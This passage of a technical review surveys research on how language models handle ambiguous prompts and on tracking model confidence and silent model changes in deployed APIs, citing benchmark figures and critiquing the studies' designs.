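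They tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 AmbigQA questions and on a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions they generated with ChatGPT. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Method | AmbigQA | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the plain answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model how sure it is that the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
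| Clarifications written by a model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that the main difficulty is thinking of a question's other readings. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities are subtle. For example, one question asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. The figures in the last row are an upper bound, since whoever wrote those clarifications already knew what was ambiguous.

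On AmbigQA, the semantic entropy of the plain answers averaged 0.47 for ambiguous questions and 0.24 for clear ones. Confidence by this measure was therefore lower on average for ambiguous questions, but the AUROC shows that the measure was almost useless for telling whether a single question was ambiguous. Another baseline combined answers given after five different sets of worked examples, and their total entropy was lower for ambiguous questions (0.41) than for clear ones (0.50). With only 200 questions, this result can't settle whether ambiguity can raise confidence. The lower entropy suggests that it can, but the AUROC of 0.554 for this baseline points slightly in the opposite direction.

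Clarifying the question also helped to predict mistakes. On 200 Google queries from Natural Questions, total entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy. On school maths problems, which are rarely ambiguous, the AUROCs were 0.897 and 0.882. The larger gain on the more ambiguous set is consistent with the clarifications exposing hidden readings. But the prompt in this test only told the model to rephrase the question, so some of the gain may come from varying the wording.

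### Readings that a particular model can answer

Hou and colleagues did not define what makes a rewritten question a clarification of the original. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a clarification and illustrates them with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

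- **Uniqueness:** a clarification has only one answer. Naming the 1967 film achieves this.
- **Faithfulness:** that answer is also a valid answer to the original question. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film fails this requirement, because it changes the subject.
- **Answer equivalence:** two clarifications with the same answer count as the same reading, however they are worded.

If every valid answer has at least one clarification, these requirements pair each answer with exactly one group of clarifications. A researcher can therefore start from an answer, find a question that leads to it, and check whether the model gives the same answer to that question.

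Tang and colleagues built a method called CircleClar on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the original question.
2. For each answer on the combined list, have the model write a clarified question that should lead to it.
3. Have the model answer that question ten times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back at least six times and more often than any other.

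Each surviving answer corresponds to a reading that the model can handle. The model should abstain if no answers survive, give the answer if one survives, and ask the user if two or more survive. Tang and colleagues report that in most of their tests, this rule worked better for choosing among the three responses than instructing the models directly.

CircleClar was compared with three other methods of recovering the set of answers, using four models and three datasets. The methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that belong in the set with the share of the set that the method found. CircleClar scored best in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On 100 carefully checked questions, it scored 0.741 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.639 for input clarification ensembling. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored lower than input clarification ensembling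 (0.689 compared with 0.779), mainly because it missed more of the readings.

These scores are hard to interpret because two design choices favoured different methods. Tang and colleagues tuned the older method's threshold on each model and dataset to maximise its score, which favoured that method. But they also chose the reference answers using a stricter version of CircleClar's test, which favoured CircleClar. An answer counted only if the model gave it in at least nine of ten attempts at the dataset's own clarified question.

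Tang and colleagues' distinction between *world ambiguity*, the number of valid answers to a question, and *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a given model can produce, underlies this reference set and matters more than the scores. A small model that can answer only for the 2016 film has no model ambiguity, so under their rule it should answer "Scarlett Johansson", because, they reason, it has no alternative to act on.

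A user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer with no warning, which is the failure that the other methods are meant to prevent. The model might also have learned that an older film exists without learning who was in it. That would be enough for it to ask which film the user means, or at least to say which film its answer is about. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer. Their measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a clarifying question would lead to a better answer from this model, but it is less suitable for deciding how much a user should trust the answer.

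Their checks also revealed problems with AmbigQA, which much ambiguity research depends on. Some questions labeled ambiguous have only one answer as worded. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", the dataset lists a version about the first woman to do so, but that is a different question. Other entries have missing readings or wrong answers. A method that correctly treats a mislabeled question as unambiguous loses points, so poor scores on AmbigQA may partly reflect errors in its labels.

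### Using ambiguity to predict errors

A system that estimates ambiguity also needs a rule for adjusting confidence based on that estimate. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict errors on clear ones, then weighted the two predictions by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous.

For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, adding the ambiguity estimate to semantic entropy raised the prediction rejection ratio by about 0.09. When the error predictor used six uncertainty measures, the estimate raised the ratio by only 0.016, from 0.555 to 0.571, and the true ambiguity labels raised it to 0.575. Most of the gain for semantic entropy alone therefore probably came from information that the other measures also contain. The researchers also chose their training settings using the same questions they report results on, which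 makes small differences less certain.

One of their examples is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has at least two valid answers, 256 for the total and 21 for the number before the game stops getting harder. Using semantic entropy alone, the system predicted a 73.8% chance of error because the model's samples disagreed. With the ambiguity estimate added, it predicted 0.0%.

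Detecting ambiguity therefore made the system trust the answer more, whereas Hou and colleagues propose detecting it in order to ask the user. The two uses follow from different scoring rules. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count an answer as correct if it fits any listed reading, so disagreement among samples is harmless when ambiguity explains it. If the answer has to fit what the user meant, the same disagreement is a good reason for doubt, and a predicted error of zero is far too low. A developer has to choose between these rules before training a system to respond to ambiguity, because they can require confidence to move in opposite directions.

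### Reading ambiguity from a model's activations

Because writing and answering several clarifications takes time, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked for a faster signal of ambiguity in medical questions. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions by removing clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with vague ones or adding mild contradictions. They then paired each clear question with its vague version, so that both covered the same topic.

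They then ran both versions through four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. On these activations they trained a probe:

ambiguity score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and kept the most accurate one.

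The probe separated vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the model and the set of questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62 on the same tests. Answering a question and scoring its ambiguity with the probe took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, hardly longer than answering alone, while methods that draw many samples took between 10 and 35 seconds. The probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide.

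To estimate the benefit for users, Liu and colleagues gave each model the vague questions and replaced a question with its original version whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points across four models and three sets of questions, with gains from 4.8 to 17.5 points.

This gain mostly measures how useful the missing details were. Every question in the test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would probably have done at least as well. The test doesn't show how often the probe would ask for clarification unnecessarily, although the probe's high AUROC suggests this would be rare on similar questions.

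A bigger concern is that the probe may detect traces of rewriting rather than vagueness. A language model wrote all the vague questions, which may have affected their length, vocabulary or style. The probe beat the other methods even when trained on only 64 questions, so whatever it detects must be very easy to find. It also worked on a medical dataset it had not been trained on, but the same procedure had produced the vague questions there too.

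Scores are much lower on questions written by people. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for AmbigQA and reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73. The comparison is not exact, because they read the activations after the model had answered and the ambiguities are subtler than a missing symptom. Still, about 0.7 seems more realistic for ordinary factual questions than 0.9 or more. Hou and colleagues achieved a similar score with clarifications written by a model.

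### Directions for ambiguity

A probe detects ambiguity but does not change the model's confidence. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tried to change that confidence using the model's internal signal of ambiguity.

They took ambiguous sentences from an existing collection and paired each one with a version that allowed only one reading. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. One clear version adds "to each other", and another says "both married". They used 907 such pairs for training, in four categories of ambiguity, including words with more than one meaning and sentences that can be parsed in more than one way.

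For each category, the researchers found a direction for ambiguity by subtracting the average activations on the clear sentences from those on the ambiguous ones. Kumaran and colleagues found their confidence direction in much the same way. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so most other differences should cancel out. The researchers then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while asking the model whether a sentence was ambiguous. They chose the layer where this changed the model's judgement of ambiguous sentences most relative to clear ones, which was usually in the lower middle of the network.

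Steering in this way did change what models wrote. One model, when asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, replied that there was no ambiguity. With the ambiguity direction added, it wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous, and its stated confidence fell from 5 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. But the question has only one reading, and the model supported its claim of ambiguity by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965. Steering a model towards ambiguity can apparently make it produce false alternatives, which would be a poor basis for asking users what they meant.

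Steering had weak and uneven effects on calibration. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, it reduced a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.543 to 0.458, but the model's answers also got worse. Steering worked best at a strength of twice the typical size of the activations, which is a very large disturbance. Nikas and colleagues also tried 20 random directions, and the ambiguity direction beat most of them in some tests but not consistently. In the other six models, any gain from steering disappeared after a standard correction of the confidence scores.

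### Building the directions into training

Nikas and colleagues got much better results when they used the directions to guide further training. Their method, DART (direction-aligned regularization for tuning), builds on *LoRA*, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each training question, DART minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ × (change outside the ambiguity directions)²

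The answer loss is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The other term penalises any change from the original model's activations, except along the ambiguity directions. The weight λ is the probability the model currently gives the right answer. As λ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the loss shifts from mostly teaching the answer to mainly restricting how the activations may change, because the model has little left to learn about the answer.

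The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. Calibration error is the smoothed ECE of token-level confidence, and F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Version of the model | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steered towards ambiguity | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with a random subspace | 0.136 | 0.614 |
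| DART with the ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

The important comparison is with the random subspace, which replaces the ambiguity directions with the same number of random ones and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Calibration error was 0.136 with the random directions and 0.090 with the real ones, so the ambiguity directions contribute something. But ordinary LoRA, which uses no directions, reduced the error by 0.416, about 92% of DART's reduction of 0.453. Its answers also had a higher F1 score than DART's. On a second measure, which combines calibration with the value of decisions based on the confidence, DART scored 0.778 and LoRA 0.777.

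The training data may explain why LoRA did so well. When a question had several readings, the researchers used the answer to each reading as a target and gave the targets equal weight. For two readings whose answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average answer loss is

−½ log p₁ − ½ log p₂

This is smallest when both probabilities are one half. The training therefore pushes the model to divide its probability between the readings, while a reward for correct answers alone pushes it to drop the less common one. Including every reading in the training data may improve token-level confidence more than any operation on the activations.

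The figures cover clear and ambiguous questions together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the ambiguous ones. The scoring also accepts an answer to any listed reading, so a model could be well calibrated by this measure without lowering its confidence when a question is unclear. DART beat LoRA on two sets of multiple-choice questions that each have one accepted answer. This suggests that the ambiguity directions affect confidence in general, which is still useful in practice. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the directions represent ambiguity itself, and they did not compare the directions with ones for difficulty or uncertainty.

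Stated confidence started out much less well calibrated than token-level confidence, and training generally improved it less.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict how likely it is to be right. This training needs examples in which low confidence is correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers to a question were correct. The preregistered design included only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

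When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774. This second run was not part of the preregistered plan, and the model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. Although none of these questions tested ambiguity, the failure of the first run suggests that a model trained only on clear questions may never learn to lower its confidence when a detail is missing, even if it learns to do so for obscure facts.

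To examine what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions covered different topics from the training questions. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. The correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it.

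The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, how concentrated the model's answers were:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Concentration is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its concentration is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if another option is right.

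On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions tracked accuracy. For one of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions from unfamiliar specialties, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

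The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but tracked concentration when Yax and colleagues tested the models on science or medicine. Across all the questions, the further a question's meaning was from the training data, the closer the prediction came to concentration. During training, the predictions also began to track concentration before they tracked accuracy.

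Their explanation is that concentration is available for any question because it is a property of the model's own state. To predict accuracy better than concentration does, a model has to have learned how well it does on a particular kind of question, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to other kinds. This may be why RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence, worked much better on questions like those in its training than on unfamiliar ones.

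Yax and colleagues used no ambiguous questions, so applying their result to ambiguity is an inference. A model that settles on one reading gives concentrated answers. If its confidence follows that concentration, it will report high confidence in "Tom Holland", and that report will accurately describe its state. The mistake is in the choice of reading, which a signal based on the concentration of answers can't detect. Training on ambiguous questions might correct the model's confidence on similar questions, but its confidence could still follow concentration when a prompt omits some other kind of detail.

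Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may have no internal way of detecting errors that it makes consistently. This is plausible for false beliefs, since a model that has learned the wrong capital of a country may have nothing to contradict it. But with ambiguous prompts, a model often has relevant information that its confidence doesn't reflect. For example, a model that always answers "Tom Holland" when asked who played Spider-Man may still answer correctly when the question specifies the 2002 film. Input clarification ensembling uses this information by measuring how much the answers change between readings of the question. It can detect this change even when the model answers each reading consistently, but a model still has to generate the relevant readings, such as the one about the 2002 film.

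## Watching confidence in deployed models

A company that runs a language model usually doesn't know which of the model's answers are right, because someone would have to check them. It can compute average confidence across all the answers with very little extra computation, so a shift in that average is a tempting warning sign. The company might use it to look for a drop in accuracy when the model stays the same but people start sending different prompts. The company or a customer might also send the same prompts every day and use a shift to detect a change in the model.

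### Estimating accuracy from a fall in confidence

For a fixed model with changing inputs, the simplest method comes from image classification. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, call it *difference of confidences*. It needs one set of examples with known answers, on which one measures both accuracy and average confidence. For new examples without answers, one measures only average confidence:

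estimated accuracy = known accuracy − (known average confidence − new average confidence)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.90 on the known examples. If its confidence falls to 0.82 on new ones, the estimated accuracy is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. Using the new confidence as the estimate would give 0.82, which is too high because the model was already overconfident by 0.10. Subtracting the drop in confidence from the known accuracy corrects for this overconfidence, as long as it stays the same size on the new examples.

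A little algebra shows how much depends on that condition. If overconfidence means average confidence minus accuracy, then

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = new overconfidence − known overconfidence

Now suppose the new prompts are unclear, and the model's confidence rises to 0.93. The estimate becomes 0.83 even if accuracy has dropped, so someone watching it would think the model had improved. If the true accuracy is 0.60, overconfidence has grown from 0.10 to 0.33, and the estimate is 0.23 too high.

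Guillory's team tested the method on twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. They used six related image sets, including sketches and video frames, and a seventh, ImageNet-A, whose collectors chose ordinary photos that such networks get wrong. They also fitted a version of the method, using artificially altered images to estimate how much accuracy drops for a given loss of confidence. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy.

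| Method | Six related sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Use average confidence as the estimate | 0.092 | 0.476 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.072 | 0.474 |
| Fitted version | 0.050 | 0.389 |

On the six related sets, the subtraction was clearly better than assuming no change and modestly better than raw confidence. Nearly all the estimates were too optimistic because confidence usually fell by less than accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the subtraction was hardly any better than raw confidence, and both were off by almost half the scale. Fitting helps when confidence falls too little in a predictable way, but it can't help much when confidence moves in the wrong direction unless the fitting examples include that kind of input.

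Earlier experiments on language models show how large the errors could be. In the medical test that removed the right option, the subtraction would have put GPT-5's accuracy at 71.0% when it was 19.2%. Llama 3 8B's stated confidence rose in the same test, so its estimated accuracy would have been 81.2% when the true figure was 15.6%. The test was extreme and its design had problems, but the errors are far too large for the design alone to explain.

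Questions with several valid answers produce the opposite error. As the number of valid answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's samples agreed with each other less, although its accuracy rose. For questions with six valid answers, the subtraction would have estimated its accuracy at 32.6%, when it was actually 61.7%. A company that trusted the estimate would have looked for a fault that did not exist.

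### Inputs that look normal

How far confidence falls also depends on how the inputs have changed. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) compared two changes that reduced an image classifier's accuracy by the same amount. They trained networks to name broad categories, such as dog or fungus, using photos of only some subtypes of each, then tested them on the missing subtypes. The right answer was always a category the networks had been trained to name, because an unfamiliar breed is still a dog.

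For comparison, they degraded photos of the familiar subtypes with 15 kinds of visible corruption at five levels of severity. They worked out how severe each kind had to be to lower accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes did. They left out the kinds that never lowered it that much within the five levels and averaged the rest. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, in percentage points.

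| Set of images | Accuracy lost (approximate) | Confidence lost, visible corruption | Confidence lost, unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 categories | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 28 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On the first set, the network's accuracy was 91.0% for familiar subtypes and about 61% for either corrupted photos or unfamiliar subtypes. Difference of confidences would have estimated 72% for the corrupted photos and 80% for the unfamiliar subtypes. Both estimates are too high, and the one for unfamiliar subtypes misses nearly two thirds of the drop.

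The network's confidence fell by 9.9 points on average in response to this kind of novelty, and it did not rise in any network that Su and colleagues tested. Their description of the network as blind to such novelty is therefore too strong. The fall was still too small, as it was in most of the experiments on unclear prompts.

They also note that nobody had tested whether language models behave the same way. Unclear prompts may be similar, because a question with a missing detail can look as ordinary as a photo of an unfamiliar breed, whereas a garbled prompt is visibly damaged. The causes differ, though, because more training can teach a network to recognize the breed but can't supply a detail the user left out.

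Some evidence suggests that a change of input can also disrupt the link between confidence and accuracy in a language model. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested how well a small model with half a billion parameters could find names, such as those of companies, in financial text when it was moved to news and tweets. Sample agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.12, far better than the 0.36 to 0.41 for a signal based on token probabilities. However, the pattern reversed among the answers with the highest agreement, where the model could be consistently wrong. A monitor that tracks only the average would miss these errors, which occur in the answers that look safest.

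### A separate correction for each kind of prompt

One possible repair is to fit a separate correction for each category, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) do for image classifiers in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A classifier trained with many examples of some categories and few of others tends to be overconfident about the common categories and underconfident about the rare ones. A single correction fitted to the overall average can get that average right while widening the gap between categories. Their method, which also combines several confidence scores, cut the error of the estimates by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

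The same reasoning applies to a mixture of clear and unclear prompts. Imagine a model with these averages:

| | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prompts | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unclear prompts | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If 10% of the prompts are unclear, overall confidence is 0.895 and accuracy is 0.82, a gap of 0.075. If the share of unclear prompts then grows to half, confidence falls only to 0.875, while accuracy falls to 0.70. Subtracting the old gap from the new confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 0.80, which is too high. The error comes from the change in the mix of prompts, since the model and its overconfidence on each kind of prompt have stayed the same. A company that corrected the two kinds separately would get exactly 0.70.

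To do this, the company has to know which prompts are unclear and have labelled examples of both clear and unclear prompts, neither of which is easy. On ambiguous questions written by people, classifiers that use a model's activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.7. Su and colleagues had similar difficulty detecting unfamiliar subtypes. Their best detection scores had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on three of the datasets and 0.56 on iNaturalist. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar photos, one of these scores flagged between 6% and 16% of the unfamiliar ones. Fitting a correction to the unfamiliar subtypes repaired most of the calibration, but a deployed system would first have to recognise those subtypes.

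### Monitors trained on labelled answers

A monitor can also learn how a model's uncertainty relates to the quality of its answers, instead of assuming that the two move together. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, built one that uses only information many services already return with each answer, namely the *log probabilities* (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens at each step. It works in four steps:

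1. At each token of a response, calculate the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens.
2. Summarise the resulting series of entropies with a few statistics, such as its mean, its maximum and its spread.
3. On answers with known correctness, train a small classifier to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right.
4. Average the predictions over a group of new answers to estimate the group's accuracy.

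They tested it on nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using ten sets of maths and science problems. In one test they trained the classifier on an easy set of school maths problems and a hard set of olympiad problems, then estimated accuracy on the other eight sets.

They also tested the method on conversations, where answers are rarely just right or wrong. They took real users' prompts in eleven categories and had GPT-5.4 Mini score each reply from 1 to 10. For each category, they trained on the other ten and predicted its average score. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual figures and, for the science problems, the average error in predicted accuracy.

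| Model | Error, science problems | Correlation, science problems | Correlation, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
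| Ministral 3 3B | 0.07 | 0.98 | −0.22 |

The method ranked the unseen sets well for almost every model on the science problems, but for only four of the nine on the conversations. For the other five, the correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The uncertainty is wide because there are only eleven categories (for GPT-OSS, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.86), so the method may work weakly for some of these five. Ministral 3 3B is the most worrying case. Most people would have deployed the monitor after seeing its correlation of 0.98 on science problems, but its correlation on conversations was slightly negative.

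Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the method suits some models and not others. They ruled out one explanation for its successes, that the judge scores long replies higher and the monitor only tracks length. The correlation between length alone and the judge's scores was 0.13 for Phi-3.5 Mini but 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, so length may account for more of the Llama result.

The monitor could often estimate a group's accuracy even when it was nearly useless for telling which answers were right. Its errors on individual answers tend to cancel out in the average. So a good estimate for last week's traffic doesn't mean that a user can rely on the score for one reply.

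The choice of training problems affected the results much more than the design of the classifier. With one training set, the typical error was between 0.20 and 0.27, depending on the model. With four sets, it was between 0.06 and 0.16. Training sets with only easy or only hard problems gave worse estimates. A much simpler method counts an answer as right if its highest entropy is below a threshold. Its typical error over all the combinations of training sets was 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the main version of the trained classifier. But the simple method needs right-or-wrong labels, so it could not learn from the judge's scores.

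None of these tests separated clear prompts from unclear ones. A model that settles on one reading of an unclear prompt gives a low-entropy answer, and a monitor trained on clear maths problems would probably score that answer highly. Training on a judge's scores would help only if the judge noticed the missing detail. According to the paper, a monitor trained on a biased judge will inherit the bias, and it needs retraining whenever the prompt instructions or sampling settings change.

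Two other papers differ on whether trained monitors are worth having when inputs change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that average token log probability, which needs no training, did at least as well as trained estimators on familiar questions and substantially better on a new mix of questions. It attributes this to the trained estimators having learned which topics were easy, knowledge that did not carry over to the new mix. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found similar losses when the programming language changed, but the trained monitor kept a slight advantage for Qwen3-Coder. The probe's AUROC fell more than that of the model's own confidence, from 0.76 to 0.67, but was still above the confidence's 0.64 after the change.

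### Detecting that the model has changed

When the prompts stay fixed, a shift in confidence can only come from the model or the system that runs it. Customers have good reason to watch for such shifts. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to detect such changes. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the model shares its hardware with other users' requests and may run on different machines. So the method repeats the request and compares averages:

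S = average over tokens of |old average log probability − new average log probability|

Suppose two tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 last week and have −0.62 and −1.10 today. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.10, so their average, S, is 0.11. To test whether this is more than noise, the method pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them into two random groups, and recalculates S each time. If almost no split gives a value as large as 0.11, the model has probably changed.

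The team tested this on five open models and 290 altered copies of them. With ten replies from each version, the method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, although it had more trouble with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions gave an AUROC of 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

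The researchers then followed 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, none confirmed any. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

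The method doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse. Swapping the old and new versions leaves S unchanged, so an update that improves a model produces the same S as a later reversal of that update. There is also no right answer to the letter "x", so the reply contains no information about accuracy. The cause of a change is uncertain too. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

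Keeping the direction of each difference would not help much. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so when some rise, others must fall. A rise in the probability of the most likely token does mean that the model has become more certain of its reply, but this can happen either because the model has learned something or because it has become overconfident.

Few services return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only the reply itself. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. The software picks between them using a setting called *temperature*, T, and lower values favour the leading token more strongly. If d is the lead of one token over the other in the model's raw scores, then with only two candidates

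P(leading token) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises one token's logit 0.05 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99%, and a few samples are enough. The method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 services. In a separate run, it monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the provider's public log, which records that the provider replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

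When a model gives two readings of an ambiguous prompt almost equal weight, a harmless update could raise agreement among its low-temperature samples from about 50% to nearly 100%. A large jump in confidence on one such prompt may therefore come from a very small change in the model. Only a consistent shift across many ambiguous prompts would indicate a general change in how the model treats them.

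### Confidence scores after further training

A customer who detects a change may want to keep using the confidence scores that worked for the old model. Difference of confidences is a poor guide to how accuracy differs between two versions of a model, because it assumes that overconfidence stays constant, and training that rewards only correct answers can raise confidence with hardly any gain in accuracy. With fixed prompts, the customer can instead find the right answers once and measure each new version's accuracy directly, at least for prompts that have agreed answers. The customer still needs to know whether a score will separate right answers from wrong ones on prompts it has not checked.

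*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, affects twelve confidence scores across six models and three tasks. It evaluated the scores with the prediction rejection ratio, so what the paper calls calibration is closer to discrimination. Scores got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, and the paper concludes that nobody can predict the direction beforehand.

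The even split may be partly an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the reported changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal and opposite. For one model on a reading task, they are +0.626 and −0.638. A model that gives its tokens high probabilities has low entropy, so the two scores should improve or worsen together. The most likely explanation is that the paper treated high entropy as high confidence, which would turn many improvements into losses and vice versa. Some of the models also could not do the task before fine-tuning. Between the first and last rounds of training, 110 of the 216 scores got worse, but only two of those changes were statistically significant. The results still show that scores can change a lot, and that it is worth testing them again after fine-tuning.

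Reinforcement learning provides a clearer example. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted several confidence estimators to Qwen2.5 3B, then applied them without refitting to a version of the model trained to search for information before answering. The table gives the AUROC on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

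| Estimator | What it uses | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | How internal activations respond to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE (random forest) | Predictions at intermediate layers compared with the final one | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE (logistic regression) | The same | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Summary of the reasoning and searches | 0.765 | 0.675 |
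| DACA | Agreement with the original pretrained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| P(Sufficient) | Whether the information gathered is enough to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

After training, CCPS went from useful to no better than guessing, while P(Sufficient) went from last place to first. Anyone who picked an estimator by testing the original model would have ended up with one of the worst for the trained model.

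The trained model also searches differently and gives different answers, so the two columns aren't measured on the same task. To control for this, Ren and colleagues gave both models the same search results and kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer. The trained model's CCPS score was still 0.133 lower. Replacing its reasoning with the original model's recovered 44% to 52% of the remaining loss for the two MICE estimators but only 11% for CCPS. Ren and colleagues attribute the loss to the shift in reasoning, which fits the MICE results reasonably well. But most of the CCPS loss remained when the text and answer were held fixed, so it probably comes from changes in the activations themselves.

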